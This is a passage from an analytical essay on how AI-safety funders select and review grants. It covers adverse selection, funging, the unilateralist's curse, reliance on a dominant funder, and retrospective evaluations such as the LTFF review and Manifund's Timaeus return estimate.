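
An outside reviewer can catch mistakes that a group of friends miss. Several commenters on the draft wanted a small independent board for difficult cases. Habryka feared that the board would have even less time than the managers and would spread responsibility so widely that nobody would feel accountable.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund now has something similar, though for a different purpose. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes nine organisations that advise Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which operates the S-process. SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, mainly because it was unsure whether the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The organisations could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. SFC at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, but later said this was a mistake and that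 the opinions were only advisory.

SFC chose organisations that it had funded or worked with before. Three of the four that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had together received recommendations of almost $2 million in 2025. The organisations understand the field, but they may also compete with the projects they review. Evaluators usually see only the number of positive and negative opinions, so they can't tell whether an objection came from a competitor. SFC's staff and the funders can see who gave each opinion, so they would have to check.

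For ordinary conflicts, another commenter on the draft recommended a simpler arrangement used in the Australian public service. An official reports any tie that a reasonable person might think could influence a decision, and a senior manager decides how to handle it. The manager might do nothing, ask for a second opinion, disclose the tie publicly or remove the official from the decision. The record stays private but is available if someone later questions the decision. The commenter thought one exchange of emails would usually be enough, which even a part-time fund could manage.

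## How one funder's choices change the value of another's

Even an intermediary with no conflicts of interest has to choose from what other funders have not funded, and its grants change what those funders do next. A donor can therefore achieve little by backing an excellent project that others would have funded anyway, and a lot by backing one that a larger funder refused.

### What a refusal means

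Adverse selection means that the opportunities left to a funder tend to be worse than average because others have already taken the good ones. Suppose 100 projects apply to a large funder and 20 of them are good. The funder is a decent judge, so it funds 16 of the good projects and only 16 of the 80 bad ones. Of the 68 projects left, four are good, or about 6%. A donor who picks from these at random is less than a third as likely to find a good project as one who picks at random from the original 100.

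Now suppose the same funder also rejects 50 lobbying groups without reading their applications, because its lawyers or its main donor won't allow lobbying. If 20% of those groups are good, the rejections don't change that share. A donor who knows only that the funder rejected all 118 projects has a 12% chance of picking a good one. If she asks why the funder rejected each project, she can tell the lobbying groups, 20% of which are good, from the other 68 projects, 6% of which are good.

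Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), who posts as Linch, gave donors a rare look at why applications are refused. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes nine cases, with details changed to protect the applicants. One academic claimed to have a new line of research in a field none of the fund's managers knew, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that many people there already worked on it. Another application came with endorsements, but the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable. Linch rejected a third applicant after looking into rumours and finding problems with the person's integrity or character.

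Other funders later paid for many of these projects. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it, and they could pay faster. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

In one case the caution was a mistake. Linch had minor worries about an applicant's history, but another grantmaker funded the applicant before Linch could finish checking, and the worries turned out to be unfounded. Linch chose the cases partly because they involved possible harm or were interesting. Most rejections happened because the managers didn't expect the results to justify the cost, so a donor can't use the list to estimate how often a rejection reflects a serious concern.

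A funder may also refuse a project because it has run out of money, as happened to some LTFF applicants in 2023. Niki Kotsenko, who commented on the post, pointed out that such a refusal is not evidence against a project, and that a weak proposal may have improved since it was refused. Nobody in the discussion knew how common each reason was.

Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that funders should spend much effort avoiding adverse selection, because missing one great success may be worse than funding many failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that a startup investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do harm, for example by paying someone combative and unconvincing to do outreach. Chen agreed that this could happen, but thought the best projects did far more good than the worst did harm, and often looked unpromising at first. In his hypothetical example, one project out of 100 does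 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding them all gives a net gain of 600.

Chen's calculation changes if a large funder has chosen first. If that funder had an 80% chance of taking the great project and a 20% chance of taking each harmful one, the remaining projects are worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 3.2 × 100 = −120, and funding them all does net harm. If great projects do look unpromising and the large funder spots them only half the time, the remaining projects are worth +180. They break even when the large funder spots great projects 68% of the time, so Chen's approach makes sense only if established funders miss outstanding projects fairly often.

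### Refusals by category

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's money, announced that it would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many subjects, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also admitted it was very likely "leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table".

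The areas included research on whether AI systems could have moral status, and support for the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning and centred on the forum LessWrong. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on AI moral status, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. A donor should therefore check the date of an exclusion before relying on it.

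Outside donors could benefit more from these exclusions if the large funder's staff recommended grants within the excluded categories. In the example above, half of the large funder's own picks were good (16 of 32). If its staff assessed the 50 lobbying groups equally well and passed their favourites to an outside donor, half of those would be good too. Coefficient Giving makes a similar offer in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), saying it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI-safety grants Good Ventures pays for. Its examples of what Good Ventures may not fund include some conservative groups working on AI policy.

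The estimate comes from an organisation that is looking for partners and doesn't show how it reached the figure. The estimate also predates a large expansion in funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Smaller funders exclude categories too. In a 2026 conversation with Chen, Oliver Habryka said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had blocked speculation grants, its fast early payments, to all advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had expected the money, which he guessed came to between $3 million and $10 million. The block is not evidence of any particular group's quality. But a funder may avoid advocacy because it thinks bad advocacy could damage the whole field, and another donor should consider that possibility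 before treating advocacy as a bargain.

### When someone else would have paid

A donor who doesn't want to fund only what a large funder has passed over could give $50,000 to a group that the large funder already likes. If the large funder would otherwise have given the group that money, it can now spend the $50,000 on its next-best grant, and the donor has in effect paid for that grant. Grantmakers call this "funging".

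Suppose the large funder's next-best grant does one unit of good per dollar. The table compares three gifts:

| The donor gives to | Good per dollar spent there | What the large funder does | Real effect per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular research group | 3 | 80% likely to have paid anyway | 1.4 |
| A group it won't fund | 1.5 | Nothing | 1.5 |
| A group that limits its share to half | 3 | Adds a dollar for each outside dollar | 5 |

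The popular group does twice as much good per dollar as the excluded one, but the donor's gift would do slightly less good there (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4). If she thinks the large funder's next-best grant is worthless, her estimate falls to 0.6.

The last row describes a real situation. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. The donor's own dollar does 3 units of good. The unlocked dollar adds only 2, because it would otherwise have done some good elsewhere, so the total is 5.

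*SFF is very suboptimal*, the 2026 complaint by an SFF evaluator, says that his colleagues gave too little thought to whether SFF's grants would displace money from Good Ventures and to how long applicants' existing money would last. The software didn't highlight either issue, and nobody had trained the evaluators to consider them. He adds that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible funders to skip the organisations it fully supports and fund good projects that it won't. SFF's reply addressed many of his other points but not this one.

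An evaluator who ignores other funders can greatly overvalue a grant. In the S-process example, one project's next $1,000 is worth 10 − 0.1*x*, where *x* is the amount it already has, in thousands of dollars. If Good Ventures is certain to give the project $60,000, an evaluator should value SFF's first $1,000 at 4. An evaluator who forgets about Good Ventures will value it at 10 and may rank the project above those that no one else is likely to fund.

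Accounting for funging creates a different risk, that funders will wait for each other. If SFF holds back because it expects Good Ventures to fund a group, and Good Ventures is waiting to see what SFF does, a group with three months of funding left may have to lay off staff. Before holding back, a donor needs to know that the larger funder has decided to fund the group.

### When one optimist is enough

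Adverse selection and funging mostly waste money, but some projects could do harm by spreading dangerous information or turning politicians against AI safety. The more funders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will pay for such a project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is true even if every funder cares only about the common good and none is biased in favour of acting.

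In their model, a project has a true value, and each funder's estimate equals that value plus a random error. A funder supports the project if its own estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one funder mistakes a harmful project for a useful one, the chance that at least one of *N* independent funders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder then mistakenly funds the project about 16% of the time. With ten funders, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. For a project twice as harmful, the chance is 2% with one funder, 21% with ten and 90% with 100. Thousands of Anthropic employees may soon have money to give, so 100 independent donors is plausible, although few projects would reach all of them.

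The winner of an auction has a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much in the view of every other bidder.

By the same arithmetic, requiring every funder to agree makes good projects more likely to be blocked. If a project worth +1 needs approval from all ten funders, there is an 82% chance that at least one will wrongly block it.

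Funders can reduce the problem without talking to one another by requiring more than a barely positive estimate of a project's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if projects are worth zero on average and their values vary as much as the funders' errors do, the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two funders and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that people misunderstand the curse when they apply it to every kind of agent, and that it isn't a flaw of collective action as such. A majority vote also works well in the model, though in practice it can reject unusual projects that a single regrantor would fund.

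The strongest objection is that much progress began with people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They suggest that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also accept that where other pressures already make people too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may bring behaviour closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. An established funder could use it against any newcomer who supports a project the funder rejected.

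### Sharing refusals

Funders who tell one another about refusals make harmful grants less likely, but if they simply copy each other's decisions, good projects are more likely to go unfunded. Suppose ten funders all copy whichever one evaluates a project first. The chance that a project worth −1 gets funded falls from 82% to 16%. But a project worth +1 now has a 16% chance of getting nothing, whereas ten independent funders would almost never all reject it. Copying also hurts projects that appeal only to a minority of funders, because they get one chance at funding instead of ten.

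Funders avoid most of this loss if each reaches a judgment before hearing the others' and then asks for facts instead of verdicts. Learning that an applicant's last report contained faked data should change any funder's mind, but learning that another funder turned the applicant down should change it only a little, especially if that funder was copying someone else.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs his own grants programme, commented on Linch's post to ask why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for such questions. Linch was working on one, and the LTFF had already been exchanging information with a team at Open Philanthropy for about a year. Data protection made it hard to share information about most applications. Chen thought checking with other grantmakers was worth the delay for grants above about $50,000. Manifund had consulted the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants on only two of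 its first 20 or so grants.

A commenter called Yellow objected that a private channel would spread negative opinions nobody would defend in public or show to the applicant. Yellow thought funders should expose faked data publicly and make up their own minds about most other things. Another commenter was uneasy about funders telling one another anything they wouldn't tell the applicant.

Linch proposed a narrower rule, under which funders should share what another funder couldn't easily find out, such as the results of a character investigation or an outside expert's view of whether the work is new. They shouldn't share the bare fact that a proposal fell below their threshold, or their opinion of published work that the other funder can read. This rule would protect minority views fairly well, but it would do less for an applicant facing a false accusation, since one harsh message could stop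 all ten funders and the applicant would never learn why.

### One funder with most of the money

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of the 2025 money in the table of funders, so a group that Good Ventures wouldn't support was competing for roughly $150 million of the $550 million listed. The other funders' share is expected to rise to 44% in 2026, or about $800 million of $1.8 billion, mostly because of growth at Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. If that money arrives and the other funders don't exclude the same groups, exclusion by Good Ventures should matter less than it did.

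Organisations that lost funding provide the clearest evidence that exclusions shape the field. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. In the winter of 2024–25, Lightcone asked the public for $3 million and raised about $2.1 million. SFF recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025, and Moskovitz himself planned to give about $5 million through Lightcone's new platform in 2026. Lightcone lost money and time because of the exclusion, but it survived. A young group without a large following might not have lasted as long.

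It is harder to show that exclusions change what people think or say, because nobody keeps a list of projects that never applied. In the 2025 podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claims that Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation limited what Open Philanthropy's staff could support. He says a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka runs one of the affected organisations, and the hosts describe the episode as one-sided. But the mechanism is plausible, and Caleb Parikh described something similar at the LTFF, where he gradually stopped considering grants that would trouble the host charity.

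In policy work, who funds a group can affect what it achieves. Coefficient Giving says that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. A field that depends on one American couple will therefore be weaker in some places even if the couple's staff choose every grant well.

There is also a serious case for having a dominant funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that the organisation's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, watched what happened to them, and seen private information about grantees that other funders don't get. A funder that sees most of a field's applications can more easily spot a false claim of novelty. If one organisation pays for most of the work, it also can't funge against itself,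 and there are fewer other funders who might back a harmful project because they overestimate its value.

A funder's size also makes some projects possible. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than four times the total SFF recommended in 2025. It also agreed to an initial $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This lets individual grantmakers back more unusual projects, but it removes some of the checking that might justify trusting a large institution.

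Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had always meant Coefficient Giving's research to be used by other donors too. More than 20 individual donors to AI safety already take its advice. They can fund groups that Good Ventures won't, which reduces the harm from its exclusions. But if the same staff advise both Good Ventures and these donors, the staff's mistakes will affect both sets of grants.

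Coefficient Giving made the mistake of starting slowly on technical safety research, and it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which chose its grants independently, had been funding some of that research in the meantime.

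## What the record of past grants shows

A good grant does more good than the same money would otherwise have done. To judge a grant afterwards, an evaluator has to estimate its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. The evaluator also has to consider what the grantmaker could have known at the time, because sensible grants often fail.

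Suppose a fund pays $50,000 for a project with a 5% chance of producing something worth $2 million and otherwise produces nothing. The expected value is $100,000, so the grant is a good bet even though the project will probably fail. Now suppose another funder was 80% likely to pay for the same project. Leaving aside what that funder does with the money it saves, the expected gain falls to $20,000, which is less than the grant, so the decision was poor even if the project succeeds. A reviewer who looked only at results would probably criticise the first grant, and would praise the second if the project succeeded.

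Nobody has applied this test to a large share of AI-safety grants. Existing reviews mostly assess whether grantees did roughly what they promised.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the broadest independent review. It covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, chosen so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, consulted few other people, and compared what he found with the purpose of the grant.

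| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received about 40% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also went well, the share of successful grants would be 74%. This is plausible, because when Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left no trace online, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants with unknown outcomes are the largest source of uncertainty in the review, and they received more money than any other group.

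Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at around 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which view counts don't measure. The other grant was $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. The centre's organiser said it had survived and moved its events online, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

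He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers but chose not to publish it. A public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and his judgments were speculative enough that some were probably wrong. That was considerate, but it means donors can't check 21 of the 23 ratings.

Sempere found the success rate disappointing, then wondered whether it showed that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. Some readers instead thought that a fund with so few failures was being too cautious. The ratings can't resolve this disagreement because they don't record how large each success was. "More successful than expected" could describe a workshop that went slightly better than planned or a project that changed the field, and one grant could account for nearly all the value in the table.

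People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better. A fund could therefore favour applicants with a track record, but newcomers would then have to work unpaid until they had one.

The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants, according to EA Funds, and Sempere rated less than 3% of them. The fund's team and the kinds of grants it makes also changed after 2019. His review is decent evidence that one group of managers mostly funded people who did something with the money, but very weak evidence about how well anyone chooses grants in 2026.

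### One failed video game

No later review of the fund has covered as many grants. Its managers commissioned some retrospective work, were unhappy with the result, and do not appear to have published a replacement before the fund closed. The argument that followed was about a single grant. *Review of past grants*, a 2024 post, criticized the fund's July 2022 award of $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. After two years, the grant had produced little visible work.

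The grant's main evaluator agreed that it had turned out badly and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage projects of this kind end the same way, and that the fund had made the grant when money was plentiful and good projects were scarce. According to another reply on the fund's behalf, the developers appeared to have put in the promised hours. The fund had not paid in stages, and would now try to tie such payments to concrete results.

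The discussion also showed how hard it is to agree on the effect of a successful project. Universal Paperclips, a free game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter and the evaluator, both well informed, disagreed about its value, and neither had done a survey. The commenter knew of nobody who had taken up AI-safety work because of the game and concluded that its long-term effect was close to zero. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

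Commenters suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on checking past grants. One calculated that for a fund that gives $1 million a year, 2% would come to $60,000 over three years, enough to hire a competent outsider for four to six months. The evaluator warned donors not to expect GiveWell's rigour from anyone funding work on the long-term future.

GiveWell's own experience supports the warning. It has the advantage of working on health programmes with measurable results, and in one review it concluded that New Incentives, which encourages childhood vaccination in Nigeria, was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had first estimated. But GiveWell (2026) found it harder than expected to review grants for advising governments on health programmes, because data sources disagreed and COVID-19 forced some grantees to change their plans. Work on AI policy has the same problems, and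 it also lacks a measure of results comparable to a vaccination rate.

### How well grantmakers predict their own grants

A funder can learn something sooner by writing down what it expects and checking whether it happens. Staff at Coefficient Giving attach forecasts to many of their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts across all the causes they fund. Prieto (2022) analysed the 743 that had been marked true or false in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*.

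He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts would score 0. About half the events happened, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. A forecaster would get about that score by giving half the events a 68% chance and the other half a 32% chance, if 68% of the first group and 32% of the second happened.

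The staff were therefore fairly honest about their uncertainty but not very good at telling which grants would reach their milestones. Prieto thinks this is partly because they spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. They were overconfident at the high end, where events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of these.

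The true figure could be worse, because investigators usually scored their own forecasts and 602 of the 1,345 that had come due had no true-or-false score. Some forecasts were also about the funder's own behaviour, which the forecaster could influence, such as whether it would want to renew the grant. GiveWell did a similar exercise using the 198 of its 660 forecasts that had resolved, and found its accuracy reasonable but with much to improve.

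Predicting milestones is a useful test of whether a grantmaker understands a project, but it doesn't show whether the project needed the money. A milestone can also be easy to predict and have little value.

### A blogger's 73 grants

Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on Astral Codex Ten, covers the outcomes of a whole portfolio of 73 grants from two rounds, including the failures. The grants totaled about $3 million, and only a few concern AI. The evidence is mostly grantees' own reports, and many grantees sent none.

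Alexander bases his overall estimate on how a venture capital investor would value the grants. Startups that came out of the grants were worth about $50 million, and an investor at that stage might own a 5% stake, worth $2.5 million. Startups made up about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable projects did as well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. He calls this a sanity check and says much of the startup value came from one company.

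He found that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy teams, which disappointed him. In theory, grants to such obvious candidates should have less counterfactual impact, but his main example seemed to need the money, and he wondered whether he just found safe choices boring. When he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would succeed, his doubt almost always proved correct. He judged those doubts after seeing the results, so this may be partly hindsight. A grantmaker could test whether such doubts predict results by recording them before making each grant.

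He was most impressed by the lobbying groups, including Good Ancestors, which got the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. But he wondered whether lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful, which would be a problem for any review that relies on grantees' reports.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund makes a much bolder claim for its regrantors. In August 2023, four of them gave a total of $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group studying how structure develops inside AI models during training. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats this money as a startup investment and concludes that it grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had given away.

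Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $143,000 from regrantors. In June 2026 it announced a merger into Resolution, the alignment research organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million. Because the regrantors supplied about 24% of Timaeus's money in 2023, Manifund credits them with the same share of the $32 million, or $7.6 million.

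The 20% is a guess, and arguably a low one, since Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who did not come from Timaeus. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

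Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself each year, but doesn't account for dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes when a startup sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the three later years, the 2023 donors would have kept about 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
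|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Half of the $160M credited to Timaeus | 133-fold | $19.1M |
| Only the guaranteed $108M counted | 36-fold | just under $5.2M |
| Later funders each take a 20% stake | 27-fold | $3.9M |
| Guaranteed money only, with those stakes | 18-fold | $2.6M |

The claim that one grant repaid the whole programme is therefore fragile. Even with the full $160 million and Manifund's 20%, it fails if each later round takes more than about 12%.

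All five rows have a deeper problem. The $160 million is what Coefficient Giving agreed to pay for research, and nobody yet knows what the research will be worth. The 53-fold return will stay the same even if Resolution spends the money and learns nothing, and it would have doubled if Coefficient Giving had offered twice as much for the same work.

The method looks even stranger when applied to small grants. In October 2023 a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Treating the $7,200 as Eleos's first funding round gives a return of about 278-fold, five times the return for Timaeus.

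### Would someone else have paid?

Timaeus's later funders partly relied on the earlier ones. Manifund says the regrantors' published reasons helped Timaeus when it applied to larger funders such as SFF, and Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that early public support played a significant role. If so, the regrantors helped Timaeus raise money, which counts in their favour, but SFF's decision is weaker evidence that they had chosen well than an independent judgment would have been.

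In Manifund's earlier, more cautious review, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Richardson judged that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that Manifund's contribution was to get the group started several months sooner and make it more secure. Hoogland also says the money let the team start months earlier.

This suggests a better test than the share of money raised, namely the chance that Timaeus would never have got as far without the regrants. Assuming its part in Resolution is worth $32 million, the regrants repay the $5.2 million budget if that chance was at least 16%. If it was 5%, they are worth $1.6 million plus the value of the early start. Either figure fits Richardson's "probable", and we can't tell from records of later grants which is closer. Finding out would require asking SFF what it would have done and asking the founders whether they would have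 kept going without pay.

The decision looks good when judged on what people knew in 2023. Evan Hubinger, the largest contributor, had mentored Hoogland and could assess him better than most funders could. The team had a detailed six-month plan and had already organised a conference on the subject. The grant was meant to test whether the approach deserved more work, and $143,000 was plausibly enough for that. The group has since published several papers on it. These reasons are a stronger defence of the grant than the 53-fold return because they would hold even if Resolution had never existed.

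### Apollo Research and Neuronpedia

Manifund lists several "top hits" besides Timaeus, and its share of the credit for them varies considerably. Regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research between August and December 2023. Apollo later built early tests for AI systems that scheme against their users, and it now has about 40 staff. But it had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, so it would have existed without Manifund. The regrantors added about 17% to that sum, and their impact depends on what Apollo did with the extra money. Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting, though it still estimates a tenfold return.

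Neuronpedia is closer to the ideal of an early bet. Its first funding was a $2,500 regrant in July 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools to study the inside of AI models. The founder first proposed a game and later changed direction, so the regrantors can claim to have spotted a capable person but not a good plan. It is also very unlikely that $2,500 alone decided whether the project survived. The listing on Manifund may have mattered more, since it brought Neuronpedia to other people's attention.

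Manifund chose these cases because they succeeded. It had an AI system rank all its past regrants in hindsight and featured the top five and the eighth. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value because giving is hits-based. That could be true if the successes were large enough, the regrants had caused them, and the cost of all the other grants was included. But donors can't judge from a list of successes whether the regrantors choose better than someone else would.

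Richardson had been more balanced, setting three favourite regrants beside three that suited the programme less well. The favourites were Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk and a survey of AI-safety research, and they received about $189,000 between them. The three poorer fits received $550,000:

- $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might speed up AI development
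- $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, to a publication by his own organisation
- $100,000 to the French group SaferAI, which may have been growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders

Austin Chen stressed that these weren't necessarily bad grants. They were mostly large grants from one busy person to organisations that already had money, so they showed little about what regranting adds. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old and that his earlier $190,000 grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models would have been a fairer example. Manifund put that grant on its 2026 list of hits. The survey was among the favourites, but Neel Nanda, who helped fund it, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

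### Why one big success proves little

Suppose one grantmaker picks a major success 1% of the time and another does so 2% of the time, which is an enormous difference in hits-based giving. The chance of at least one major success in 100 grants is 63% (1 − 0.99^100) for the weaker grantmaker and 87% (1 − 0.98^100) for the better one. A donor who thought either was equally likely to be running a fund, and then learned that its 100 grants included at least one major success, should raise the probability that the better one runs it only from 50% to 58%.

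This evidence gets weaker as the number of grants grows. Manifund's regrantors have backed 201 projects. Over that many independent choices, the chooser with a 1% success rate would have an 87% chance of at least one hit, and the chooser with a 2% rate would have a 98% chance, so almost any programme of this size would have a success like Timaeus.

Counting hits can help distinguish a better chooser of grants from a weaker one, but it takes many grants. After 100 grants each, the better chooser is ahead 61% of the time, tied 21% of the time and behind 18% of the time. Exactly one hit in 100 grants is slight evidence that a fund is the weaker chooser, because the weaker chooser would get that result 37% of the time and the better one 27%. Each would have to make roughly 900 grants for the better one to be ahead 95% of the time. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 in nine years, and its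 managers changed several times over that period.

The problem is worse for individual regrantors. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made an average of 15 grants each. If all of them had the same 1% chance of a hit on each grant, about three would have at least one hit through luck alone. A donor who gave larger budgets to those three would be rewarding chance.

A fund's record is a fairly good measure of ordinary success but a very poor measure of its chance of a hit, which donors care about most. If one fund's grantees deliver what they promised 48% of the time, as in Sempere's review, and another's do so 60% of the time, 100 grants from each are enough to put the second fund ahead about 95% of the time. But a fund can raise its delivery rate by choosing safe projects, which may lower its chance of a hit.

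### What science funders have learned

Public science funding offers far more grants to study. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about which applications were better. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so the sample lacked weak applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that reviewers who agree reasonably well about a full set of applications can appear not to agree at all when only the best are considered.

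In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. They used the spread of the panel members' scores to simulate what other, equally qualified panels would have decided. In the simulations, about 9% of the proposals always won funding and 61% never did. For the remaining 29%, the result depended on who scored them.

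Whether scores predict results also depends on which applications one compares. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for the applicants' past records. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that, among applications reviewers had placed in the top fifth, scores were a poor guide to which would be most productive.

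Together, these studies suggest that expert reviewers can reject weak applications but have trouble ranking strong ones. The same is probably true in AI safety, which would mean that a fund's exact threshold matters less than its managers' ability to recognise the bottom half. The size of the effect may differ, though. NIH reviewers read long proposals from established laboratories, while a small AI-safety fund often judges a newcomer on a few pages. Disagreement could easily be greater there, especially if one manager decides alone, without other reviewers' scores to average out her errors. She may also know the applicant's work personally, which an NIH reviewer often doesn't.

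Citations are also a poor guide to the value of AI-safety work, because a policy memo can matter without being cited and a widely cited paper can make AI systems more capable without making them safer.

Some science funders award grants partly by lottery. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen its Explorer Grants at random from the proposals that a panel judges sound and potentially transformative. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% did for other kinds. The survey did not test whether a lottery produces better research.

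The best reason for an AI-safety fund to try a lottery would be to learn what difference its grants make. The fund could reject applications that look harmful or hopeless, fund the few it is sure about, and draw lots among the borderline cases. Two years later, it could compare the winners with the losers. Since only chance separated the two groups, the difference in their outcomes would estimate the counterfactual impact of the money, taking into account any support the losers received from other funders.

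If half of the winners and 30% of the losers ended up doing useful safety research, it would take about 90 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in its busiest year, and at that pace it might have reached those numbers in a year or two. A new fund with enough money for a dozen grants would have to pool its results with other funds. The comparison would also reveal little about rare, exceptional successes, since even 90 winners might include only one or none.

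## How a donor can test a recommender

Few recommenders have made enough grants for a donor to judge them by results. A donor can still test their reasoning, most easily by reading what they have written about their grants.

### Reading the grants

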